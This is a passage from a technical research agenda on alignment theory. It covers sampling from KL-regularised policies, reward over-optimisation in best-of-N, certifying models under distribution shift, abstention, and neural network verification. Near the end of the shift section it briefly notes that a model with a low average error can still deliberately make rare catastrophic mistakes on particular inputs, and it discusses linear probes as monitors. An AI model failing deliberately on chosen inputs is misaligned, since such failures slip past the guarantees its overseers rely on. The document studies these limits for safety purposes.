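Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the difference with responses of length H over three symbols, a, b and c. The reference model picks each symbol uniformly at random, and the reward rules out any response containing c. This strict ban is the limit of the objective as β goes to zero. A random response avoids c with probability (2/3)^H. At H = 100, rejecting whole responses takes about 4 × 10^17 tries on average, or 13 years at a billion tries a second. A sampler that rejects each c as it appears needs an average of 1.5 proposals per symbol,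 or about 150 in total.

### The value function

Rejecting symbols one at a time works in this example because it is obvious which symbols to reject. In general, a step-by-step sampler needs the value function, the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways in which π_ref might complete a partial response:

$$V(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid y_{1:h}\right]$$

Given the true V, the sampler produces an exact sample from π* by drawing each next token with probability proportional to the token's probability under π_ref times the value of the extended response. With rejection at each step, the running time grows in proportion to H times the per-step coverage.

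The hard part is now computing V, which is an average over exponentially many completions. Suppose the response lists truth values for the variables of a 3-SAT formula, π_ref flips a fair coin for each, and the reward accepts only satisfying assignments. In the four-variable formula from the first section, once a is true, three of the four completions with b false satisfy the formula, and two of the four with b true do. An exact sampler must therefore make b false with probability 3/5. Computing such fractions for every formula means counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard.

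Developers can instead train a network to estimate V. They use π_ref to complete many partial responses, record the rewards, and fit the network to the results. If high-reward completions are very rare, the training data will include almost none for the network to learn from.

Small errors in the estimate can add up. In the three-symbol example, suppose the estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest symbol is a, and correct otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the sampler picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 100 symbols it produces 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, a difference well within the standard deviation of about 5. Over 10,000 symbols it produces 5,238 instead of 5,000, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, for sequences of H symbols, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the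 target is at least of order ε√H until it levels off at a constant. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Its maximum is 1, and in this example it reaches about 0.98 at 10,000 symbols.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, keeps the same imperfect value function but lets the sampler delete tokens. It performs a random walk over partial responses. At each step it stays put with probability 1/2, and otherwise does one of two things:

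- It adds a token, with weight equal to the token's probability under π_ref times the estimated value of the extended response.
- It deletes the last token, with weight equal to the estimated value of the current response.

Errors in the estimate now cancel, because if the estimate for a partial response is 10% too high, the walk is more likely to enter it but also more likely to back out. Each link between a partial response and its extension has a weight equal to the extension's probability under π_ref times its estimated value. In the long run, the time the walk spends at any point is proportional to the total weight of the links there. A complete response has only one link. If the sampler uses the true reward for complete responses, that link has weight π_ref(y|x)·e^(r/β), which is the target probability up to a constant factor. Errors in the estimates for partial responses therefore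 change how much time the walk spends at them, but not the relative frequencies of complete responses.

The walk settles down quickly enough for the cancellation to be useful. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run ends on a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so repeating runs until one does takes about H³ steps in total for fixed ε. A known modification reduces this to about H². The technique generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum used in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into accurate random samples of them.

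The condition on the errors is hard to meet because it covers every partial response, whereas training a network controls only its average error. A second theorem by Rohatgi and colleagues needs only a bound on average errors and does not require the true reward, but its guarantee is weaker. Under this theorem, VGB gives most of the responses that π* favours a probability not much smaller than their probability under π*, and the bound on the number of steps grows like H⁵.

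Even that theorem averages the errors over responses from π*, while the training data come from π_ref. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a value function whose average error under π_ref is only 2^(−H/2), but it contains no information about one response that holds half of π*'s probability. Estimates can therefore have a very small average error on the training distribution and still be useless for reaching the target. Value functions do help, although they are a kind of side information dismissed in premise 4 of the hardness argument, but ordinary training does not guarantee estimates that are good enough.

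### Experiments with VGB

The most informative test used strings of balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of 32 brackets, of which 80% were square and 20% round, then had it complete a prefix of 16 round brackets, which was unlike most of its training data. They estimated the value function from 10,000 of the model's own completions. They then drew 3,000 completions with each method, without using the true reward. In the table, block best-of-8 proposes eight next tokens at each step and keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

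| Method | Average steps | Correct completions | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step by step, no backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-8, one token at a time | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Block best-of-8 is accurate but loses most of the variety that π* would have. VGB keeps the variety but takes many more steps. The momentum version, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, eliminates most of those extra steps.

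A further test on 12 unusual prefixes did use the true reward at the end, so every completion was correct and only the distribution of completions could be wrong. On all 12, VGB had a lower error than step-by-step sampling in where opening brackets fell, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum version did no better than step-by-step sampling. Whole-response rejection, which is exact, needed only 16 to 58 attempts on average, so these problems were too small to test the exponential gap that the theory predicts.

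The results were more mixed with an existing language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In writing test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of about 70 compared with 92. The two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object or the number of distinct answers.

Another task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The standard method blocks each token that contains the letter but does not look ahead. In one case the model wrote about "hamburgars", presumably because it had already generated the start of the word when the usual ending was blocked. VGB used only a crude formula in place of a trained value function, but GPT-4o-mini judged its text coherent more often than the standard method's.

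### A lower bound from coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, within a certain model of computation, even a cleverer algorithm cannot find good responses without drawing so many samples. In their model, the learner is not given the reward, and each query to it is counted. Each response has d numerical features, and differences in reward are linear in those features. The learner may sample from π_ref, or from π_ref reweighted by any linear reward, but it gets the features of a response only after drawing it.

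The proof hides one high-reward response y* that π_ref rarely produces. A reweighted policy is likely to produce y* only if its reward points in nearly the right direction in d-dimensional space, and searching for that direction by trial takes exponentially many attempts in d. The alternative is to draw from π_ref until y* turns up, which takes about C draws. For rewards between 0 and 1 and d of at least 1/β³, the number of draws is at least of order

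$$\min\{C,\ e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$$

unless the learner queries the reward at least |Y|/8 times, where |Y| is the number of possible responses. The bound counts draws, so it depends on no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. But it is a worst-case result about a constructed reference model and reward, and it covers only learners that treat the model as a source of complete responses.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in C and the other parameters. It queries the reward mainly for responses whose features differ from those of earlier responses, so the number of queries does not depend on C. If the learner can also sample continuations of partial responses, and a linear model can represent π* token by token, then the running time depends on per-step coverage instead of whole-response coverage.

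Another of their theorems concerns algorithms that explore only by sampling from the policies they are training, as most methods that modify the training loss do. No such algorithm can be efficient in both reward queries and running time, assuming a version of the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) that also covers randomised algorithms. The refutation of ETH in October 2026 disproves that version too. The theorem's conclusion may still be true, but it needs a new proof.

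The coverage bound explains why a good reference model helps. Suppose one model gives a desired kind of response once in a thousand attempts and another gives it once in a billion. A learner that depends on chance to find such a response needs a million times as many samples from the second model. On this account, preference training works well when pretraining has already made the desired behaviour reasonably likely, because training then mostly has to select that behaviour. Producing behaviour that the reference model almost never shows is much harder, unless feedback on partial responses can guide the search.

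### Imperfect rewards and best-of-N

So far the reward has been correct by definition. In practice, a reward model only estimates the true reward, and more computation can then make matters worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied this for best-of-N, the method of drawing N responses from π_ref and returning the one that the reward model scores highest. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π_ref, and let A be the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from some good policy π used for comparison. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the good policy's true reward by at most

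$$\frac{A}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

As N increases, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good response, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. With A = 16 and ε = 0.01, the best choice of N is around 220, which gives a shortfall of about 0.22. At N = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues proved that on some problems the actual shortfall grows this way.

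They also proved that no algorithm, however much computation it uses, can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ε√A, which is 0.01 in this example. This limit comes from the information available, so only a better reward model or a reference model with better coverage can lower it.

Huang and colleagues reach that limit, up to a constant factor, by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The resulting target policy multiplies π_ref by a factor that grows linearly with the estimated reward, rather than exponentially as in π*. Rejection sampling then takes about R/β draws, while sampling π* can take e^(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 20 draws compared with 485 million. Earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite shows that π* computed from an imperfect reward can miss the optimal guarantee whatever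 the value of β.

This counts heavily against premise 5, the claim that no weaker target is good enough. When the reward is imperfect, the exact optimum of the usual objective can take more computation to sample than an easily sampled alternative and also score worse on the true reward.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with N = 8,192 on school mathematics problems, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, the two methods raised accuracy by similar amounts, 13.1% and 12.4%. Over-optimisation therefore occurs in ordinary models, but its size depends on the quality of the reward. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant.

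### The target for models and rewards in use

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, offer a way to measure how close real methods come to the target. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and averaging shows that the gain in expected reward from π_ref to π* is exactly

$$\beta\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^*)]$$

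The gain also equals a covariance under π_ref, so one can estimate it from the reference model's responses before any training. Repeating the estimate for many values of β gives the largest possible gain at each level of KL divergence.

The experiments tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model on safety, using 10,000 responses per prompt to estimate the limit. Best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, came close to the limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short even with the best settings from an extensive search. Since a simple method nearly reached the limit, intractability cannot explain why PPO and GRPO fell short. The comparison favours best-of-N in one respect, because it draws N responses for every prompt while a trained policy draws only one.

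These results cover only targets fairly close to the reference model. Best-of-N can select a response only if it appears among the N draws, so it can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then at most ln N, or 9.2 for N = 10,000. The estimate of the limit has the same ceiling, because reweighting 10,000 samples cannot give an estimated KL divergence above ln 10,000. If π* is further away than this, the experiment could not have detected that.

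Longer responses can easily exceed that ceiling. If a policy's KL divergence from π_ref averages only 0.03 nats per token, it reaches 30 nats over 1,000 tokens, and coverage is at least e^30, or about 10^13. Avoiding the letter "e" shows the same problem on a small scale. Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts at 32 tokens, so whole-response rejection takes about 1,700 tries. At the same success rate per token, a 320-token response would take about 10^32 tries.

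A sampler that can only draw and reject whole responses can therefore need exponentially many draws even in cases that aren't contrived. Step-by-step sampling with a decent value function may avoid this problem. The claim that every method fails is supported only for constructed rewards, such as those that encode a 3-SAT formula or a one-way function. When β is moderate, the target is easy to sample from for any model and reward, because rejection sampling takes at most e^(R/β) draws on average, regardless of response length. That is about 1,100 draws when R/β = 7.

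How hard the target policy is to sample in practice therefore depends largely on the reward. For politeness or the refusal of harmful requests, a capable reference model probably gives acceptable responses often, and its partial responses are fairly easy to judge. A high reward from a proof checker or software tests, however, can require solving a hard problem, and a half-finished proof may give little sign of whether it will succeed, so hard instances can arise without anyone constructing them.

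## Keeping a guarantee when the inputs change

The previous section described a value function that was accurate on the reference model's responses but useless for reaching the target policy. Any trained model can fail similarly when developers train and test it on one distribution of inputs, D, and people use it on another, D′. The ideal target is a guarantee that, whatever D′ is, the model errs on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from it.

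Suppose a model decides whether an AI agent may delete a file. Let a be 1 if the file's owner has agreed and −1 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the file is in a temporary folder and −1 otherwise. In the training data, owners agreed to the deletion of every temporary file and no others, so a and b are always equal. The rules "allow if a = 1" and "allow if b = 1" therefore give the same answers on all the training data. If the first rule is right and a and b differ in 10% of new requests, a model that learned the second rule gets that 10% wrong.

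No amount of computation can fix this, because the training data would look the same if the second rule were right. Any model's error rates under the two possibilities add up to at least 10%, so under one of them it errs on at least 5% of new requests. More data from D would not help either, but a label for a single request where a and b differ would show which rule is right.

The learner can detect the problem using only unlabelled requests from D′, which are usually easy to collect. With two features, it can simply count how often a and b differ, which is in 10% of cases. With d features and a large class of candidate rules, detection can be computationally hard. The learner has to find out whether any two rules agree on D but disagree on much of D′, and the number of pairs usually grows exponentially with d.

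### Discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the standard measure of this kind of change, building on earlier work by Shai Ben-David and others. Discrepancy distance is the largest change in how often two rules from a class C disagree:

$$\mathrm{disc}(D,D') = \max_{f_1,f_2\in C}\left|\Pr_{D}[f_1\ne f_2]-\Pr_{D'}[f_1\ne f_2]\right|$$

If C contains only the two rules about files, the discrepancy is 0.1. Two distributions can differ greatly and still have a discrepancy of zero, for instance if they differ only in features that no rule in C uses.

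Write err(h) and err′(h) for the error rates of a rule h on D and D′, and let λ be the smallest value of err(f) + err′(f) for any f in C. A small λ means that some single rule works well on both distributions. Then, for every h in C,

$$\mathrm{err}'(h) \le \mathrm{err}(h) + \mathrm{disc}(D,D') + \lambda$$

To prove this, let f be the rule that attains λ. On D′, h can err only where it disagrees with f or where f errs. Moving from D′ to D changes the rate of disagreement between h and f by at most the discrepancy. On D, h and f can disagree only where one of them errs, so they disagree at a rate of at most err(h) + err(f). Adding these up gives the bound. In the file example, err(h) and λ are both zero, so the bound is 10%, which is exactly the error of the wrong rule.

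Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that one cannot in general estimate λ without labels from D′. Estimating the discrepancy needs only unlabelled inputs, and not many if the VC dimension of C is small, but it requires finding the maximum over all pairs of rules, which is difficult.

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is NP-hard even for halfspaces. A halfspace labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on, as a single artificial neuron with a hard threshold does. The proof starts from a set of points, about half labelled +1 and half −1. For such a set, earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to tell whether some halfspace fits nearly all the labels or no rule with a flat or quadratic boundary does noticeably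 better than guessing.

Let D be the distribution of positive points and D′ the distribution of negative ones. If some halfspace fits nearly all the labels, then it disagrees with the constant rule "always −1" on almost all of D and almost none of D′, so the discrepancy is close to 1. Conversely, if two halfspaces disagree much more often on one distribution than on the other, then whether they disagree on a point predicts its label better than guessing, and the region where they disagree has a quadratic boundary. Anyone who could tell a discrepancy near 1 from one near 0 could therefore solve the original problem. As in other reductions, the hard instances are contrived.

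### Limits that come from missing information

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner whose labels all come from D must assume that the two input distributions are close and that some rule in the class has low error on both. It needs both assumptions even if the correct label for each input stays the same. The file example fails because its two input distributions are not close, although it meets the other two conditions.

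*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives a short proof that any guarantee must weaken roughly in proportion to λ. Suppose D′ has the same inputs as D but every correct label is reversed. The learner receives the same data as it would without the reversal, so it produces the same model, and a model that is right on D is wrong on all of D′. Here λ is 1, because every rule errs on each input under one labelling or the other. Klivans et al. call the case contrived, but a milder version could arise if people's wishes change while their requests look the same.

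The amount of data can also be an obstacle. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how D and D′ are related, and even if a class with small VC dimension contains a perfect rule for D′. In ordinary PAC learning, the small VC dimension would be enough to limit the number of samples needed. The paper also identifies settings in which most of the samples can be unlabelled inputs from D′, and the number of labels needed then falls back to its usual level.

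All these results apply to learners with unlimited computing power, so they would stand even if P = NP.

### Certifying the model or rejecting the new inputs

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan respond with a weaker target, testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner receives labelled inputs from D and unlabelled inputs from D′. It then either rejects, or accepts and outputs a model h. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

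- Soundness: if the learner accepts, h errs on at most a fraction ε of D′.
- Completeness: if D′ is the same as D, the learner accepts.

The definition doesn't restrict the inputs in D′, but its basic form assumes that one rule in C labels both distributions perfectly, so λ = 0.

Testing directly whether D′ equals D can take a number of samples exponential in d. Moment matching is cheaper because it compares only some averages. A moment of degree k is the average of a product of k coordinates, counting repeats. The algorithm has two steps:

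1. Estimate all the low-degree moments of D′, and reject if any of them is not close to the same moment of D.
2. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial p of degree k to the training labels, and label new inputs by the sign of p.

In the file example, a and b might each average zero in both distributions, so their degree-1 moments would match. But the average of the product ab is 1 in training and 0.8 in the new data, so the learner would reject.

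Matching moments is enough to certify p because the squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. If those moments match, any two such polynomials that are close on D are also close on D′. Suppose the true rule f always lies between two polynomials that are close to each other and to p on D. All three polynomials are then close on D′ as well. Since f lies between two of them, p must also be close to f on D′, even though the learner has seen no labels there.

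The degree determines how much computation is needed. With 100 features there are 5,150 moments of degree up to 2, about 4.6 million of degree up to 4, and about 350 billion of degree up to 8. The table gives the running times that Klivans and his co-authors proved, some of them with extra techniques. The notation Õ ignores logarithmic factors. An intersection of k halfspaces accepts an input only if all k halfspaces accept it.

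| Rules | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave | Noisy | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Exact | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | Noisy | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | Noisy | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random bits | Noisy | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

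The method in the second row beats plain moment matching by treating two cases separately. If both labels are reasonably common in training, the learner can locate the boundary very precisely and check that few new inputs fall where the boundary's position is still uncertain. If one label almost never appears, the learner can't locate the boundary, but it can compare a few moments to check that the new inputs are not spread out much further than the old ones. If they aren't, it can safely give every input the common label.

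Noisy labels make λ positive, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how much the bound multiplies λ. The general moment-matching theorem allows an error of 32λ + ε, which is useless if λ is 3%, because 32λ is then 96%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the bound to about λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error that any rule in C achieves on D. If λ is 3% and opt is 1%, this bound is about 4% plus ε.

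Stavropoulos removes opt by changing the learner's goal. The model h must disagree with each rule f in C at a rate of at most err(f) + ε on D′. This condition doesn't use labels from D′, but applying it to the rule that attains λ gives err′(h) ≤ λ + ε.

### Lower bounds for certification

Some classes are much harder to certify than to learn. A monotone function of d bits never switches from positive to negative when a bit changes from 0 to 1. Without distribution shift, known algorithms learn monotone functions on random inputs in about 2^√d time for a fixed ε, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that, once d is large, a TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) samples from D or from D′, or about a trillion samples for d = 1,000. The same bound holds for convex sets with Gaussian inputs.

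The reason is again missing information. A monotone function can take arbitrary labels on a large random set of inputs near the middle of the range, where few inputs are comparable with one another. That set can be such a tiny share of all inputs that the training data give no information about its labels. If D′ consists of only those inputs, a modest sample looks like ordinary random data, so the learner has to accept and can only guess the labels.

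For halfspaces, the known lower bounds are on computation, and they apply to statistical-query algorithms. These algorithms can query the approximate average of any bounded function over the data but never see individual examples. Gradient descent and moment matching are both of this type. The bounds need no unproven assumption, but they don't apply to algorithms that use the data in other ways.

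Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) proved the first such bounds for TDS learning in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*. They constructed a distribution D′ that looks Gaussian in every direction but one. Along that hidden direction, a small share of the inputs lies far from the centre, but the low-degree moments exactly match those of a Gaussian. A halfspace whose boundary lies far out in the hidden direction gives almost every training input the same label, so the training data do not reveal the direction. A sound learner must still detect the distant inputs, and any statistical-query algorithm needs complexity of about d^(log 1/ε) to do so. This essentially matches the running time in the second row of the table.

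The bound holds when d is at most of order ε^(−1/4). With d = 100 features, and ignoring constants, ε must be about one in 100 million or smaller. Error rates that low matter mainly where a single failure could be catastrophic.

The difficulty for a single halfspace disappears if at least a fraction ε of the training inputs has each label. For a safety classifier, this is a reason to include enough examples of harmful inputs in training. Intersections of two general halfspaces still need about d^(log 1/ε) time under this condition. But if all the boundaries pass through the origin, the condition allows polynomial time for intersections of any fixed number of halfspaces.

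Stavropoulos's stronger guarantee is harder to achieve. A learner that meets it can also solve ordinary learning problems with noisy labels, so for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, a statistical-query lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) applies to such a learner.

### Testing one trained model

A user who already has a trained model does not need to compare all pairs of rules. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define localised discrepancy, which compares the trained model f̂ only with a neighbourhood N of rules that might be the true one:

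$$\max_{f\in N}\left(\Pr_{D'}[\hat f\ne f]-\Pr_{D}[\hat f\ne f]\right)$$

If the true rule is in N and this number is small, f̂ does almost as well on D′ as on D. A smaller neighbourhood makes the test easier but training harder, because training has to bring f̂ closer to the true rule.

For intersections of halfspaces, the test mainly checks whether too many new inputs fall close to one of f̂'s boundaries and whether the new inputs are too spread out. It rejects if either is true. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that if both labels are common enough, any intersection that nearly agrees with f̂ on Gaussian inputs can differ from it only near those boundaries or far from the centre. The test takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. It also accepts many distributions quite unlike D, including some with several peaks or heavy tails, although the basic definition doesn't require it to accept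 any distribution other than D.

This moves most of the computation to the developer, who trains once, while each user runs a test that takes little compute. But training takes time poly(d)·exp(O(k⁵/ε)), which can be far too long to be practical even though it is polynomial in d for fixed k and ε. With two halfspaces (k = 2) and ε = 0.1, k⁵/ε is 320, so the exponential factor would be about 10^139 if the hidden constant were 1.

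### Abstaining on single inputs

A TDS learner that rejects gives no answers on D′. In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser proposed an alternative called PQ learning, in which the model can abstain on individual inputs. It may abstain on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. On D′, the probability that it answers and is wrong must also be at most ε. In the file example, such a model would abstain whenever a and b differ, and answer the other 90% of new requests correctly.

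Their algorithm works under extreme shifts, but it relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule for any data set, a task that is NP-hard even for simple classes of rules. In 2021 Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed that PQ learning is exactly as hard as reliable learning. In reliable learning, a rule must almost never make one kind of error, such as a false alarm, and otherwise do as well as possible.

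Rejecting a whole distribution looks like a much easier task than judging each input. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that if D can be any distribution, an efficient algorithm for one task gives an efficient algorithm for the other. The main step is to use the TDS learner's rejections. A learner that rejects after seeing m samples has told D and D′ apart, so it must be possible to tell them apart from a single sample with an advantage of about 1/m over guessing. By repeating this, the algorithm splits the inputs into three kinds of region:

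- regions where the TDS learner accepts, in which the model uses the learner's answers;
- regions that contain almost only new inputs, in which the model abstains;
- regions that contain almost only training inputs, in which any answer will do because new inputs rarely land there.

TDS learning of halfspaces with no assumption about D is therefore at least as hard as PAC learning of DNF formulas, which join "and" clauses with "or". In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues described learning DNF formulas as a long-standing open problem. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness would be, because a fast algorithm for learning DNF formulas would remove the barrier without implying that P = NP.

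The same paper shows that the learner can avoid this problem if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees D′. It can then learn halfspaces efficiently with abstention, whatever D and D′ are. The learner first transforms the data so that a sizable fraction of the points lie well away from the boundary. It then uses queries to estimate the boundary's direction, labels only the points clearly on one side, and repeats the process on the rest. The model abstains on any new input that no round can label with confidence.

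This counts against premise 4, the claim that side information does not help. Developers can write unusual test cases, pay people to label them, and choose the training distribution. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that efficient learners can learn some classes of Boolean functions from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution itself. Matching the training data to expected use is therefore not always best.

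### Predictors that hold in every environment

Another approach is to train on data from several environments and look for a predictor that works in all of them. If b tracks a in one office but not in another, only the rule based on a works in both. Researchers hope that such a predictor relies on causal relationships, which should still hold in new environments, rather than on coincidences.

In the linear version of the problem, the learner looks for a set of features whose best linear predictor is the same in every environment. Yihong Gu and colleagues proved in 2025 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a non-trivial set of this kind exists, even with only two environments. With d features, trying every set means checking 2^d of them. Searching one feature at a time is unreliable because adding a feature can destroy the invariance and adding another can restore it. If P ≠ NP, an efficient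 method's estimates can, in the worst case, improve arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate.

Gu and colleagues also give a method that is efficient under additional conditions. One setting moves its answer gradually from the most predictive formula to the causal one. The hardness result is again about the worst case, and it assumes the developer has no prior idea which features are causes. In the file example, anyone who knows what the features mean would choose a.

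### Large networks

The hardness results apply to networks as a class, because a learner that could certify every network could also certify halfspaces, which are networks with one neuron. The algorithms are harder to extend. Among the results covered here, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends them furthest, with a polynomial-time TDS learner for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. The learner assumes that the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition on their tails, but it assumes nothing about the new inputs.

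Some systems do contain halfspaces, such as a linear probe, which is a linear rule fitted to a large network's internal activations. Developers can use one to monitor for harmful requests. The boundary test applies to the probe in principle, but the theorem assumes Gaussian training data, and the stated sample bound includes a term of 20d⁴, which is about 6 × 10^15 inputs for 4,096 activations. The two checks may be useful as warnings with far fewer inputs, but without the guarantee.

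The class of all large networks is so flexible that, for almost any trained network, it contains another that agrees with it on D but disagrees on nearly every input that D never produces. If D′ consists mostly of inputs that D never produces, the discrepancy is close to 1, and a sound test must reject even if the trained network would have done well on D′.

Many functions fit the training data, so what real networks do on new inputs depends on which of these functions training tends to select. *Learning Theory*, another AISI research agenda, calls these tendencies inductive biases and includes the question of how the optimiser, architecture and order of the training data shape them. For localised discrepancy, a useful neighbourhood N would contain only the networks that training might plausibly have produced. Nobody has yet described that set precisely enough to build a test on it.

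A rough substitute is to train several networks from different random starting points and count how often they disagree on the new inputs. Frequent disagreement is a good reason to reject, but agreement is weaker evidence because all the networks may have learned to rely on the folder if it is easier to detect than the owner's consent.

### The cost of rejecting

Neither TDS learning nor PQ learning limits how often the system refuses to answer once the inputs have changed. TDS learning requires acceptance only if D′ equals D, and a PQ learner may abstain on every new input if D′ is different enough. A model that screens a million deletion requests a day and abstains on 10% of them would send 100,000 a day to human reviewers. If a wrong answer costs 100 times as much as a review, abstaining is worthwhile only when the risk of error is above 1%.

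This calculation assumes that abstaining is safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the data unusable, and in an emergency a delay can do as much harm as a mistake. The option to reject inputs is most useful if the system can check them before it starts, or if it has a harmless default.

Acceptance also does not rule out serious harm. The guarantee bounds the average error over D′, so with an ε of 1% a system can still make rare catastrophic mistakes, including ones it deliberately makes on particular inputs. AISI therefore treats settings where one error can cause large-scale harm as a separate problem.

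AISI also notes that abstaining can remove a model's responses to difficult inputs from its training. It asks for methods that let a model abstain on such inputs while its overseer still learns as much as possible. Human review can supply some of the missing information. If the two rules about files are the only candidates, one reviewer's decision on a request where a and b differ settles which rule is right, and the model can stop abstaining on such requests. Richer classes of rules require many more decisions, and the model will need new decisions whenever the inputs change again.

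## Proving that a network never misbehaves

The guarantees in the previous section limit how often a model errs, so they still allow rare failures that do great harm. Verification instead tries to prove that the network meets a stated condition on every input in a region, however unlikely that input is. If the network does not meet the condition, the developer wants an input that violates it.

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. It outputs the result if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a function called ReLU. Let g(x) be the network's output on input x, and let X be a box, a region that sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. The verification problem is to decide whether

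$$g(x) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

for a given threshold τ. An input in X with g(x) > τ is a counterexample.

### Writing the condition down

Suppose the agent from the previous section has a network that scores two options, deleting a file and keeping it. "Never delete without the owner's agreement" then means that deleting scores no higher than keeping whenever a = −1. This has the required form, where g is the difference between the scores, τ is 0, and X fixes a at −1 while the other inputs vary.

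Verification works here only because the owner's agreement is one of the inputs. An agent that reads emails has to infer agreement from text, so X would have to be the set of all texts in which the owner has not agreed, and nobody can write a formula for that set. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, since anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Honesty and respect for a user's intentions are at least as hard to formalise, so for most of the properties people care about, there is no formal condition to verify.

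The properties researchers can formalise usually compare a network's outputs on related inputs. Robustness requires that an image keep its label when no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Monotonicity requires, for example, that a credit-risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Non-interference requires that the output not depend on inputs marked as secret. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking monotonicity or non-interference is as hard for ReLU networks as the basic verification problem. Wurm also warns that exact non-interference is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will depend on it slightly and fail the test, typically by a margin too small to matter.

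A second network can stand in for a missing formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree. A harm classifier could serve the same purpose for a language model. The proof would then show that no output gets a high harm score, but it would not rule out harmful outputs that the classifier misses.

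### Small networks that are hard to verify

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because fixing which neurons are on and which are off makes the network a linear function, so linear programming can efficiently find its largest output and check for a counterexample. But n neurons have up to 2^n on-off patterns. Confirming that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

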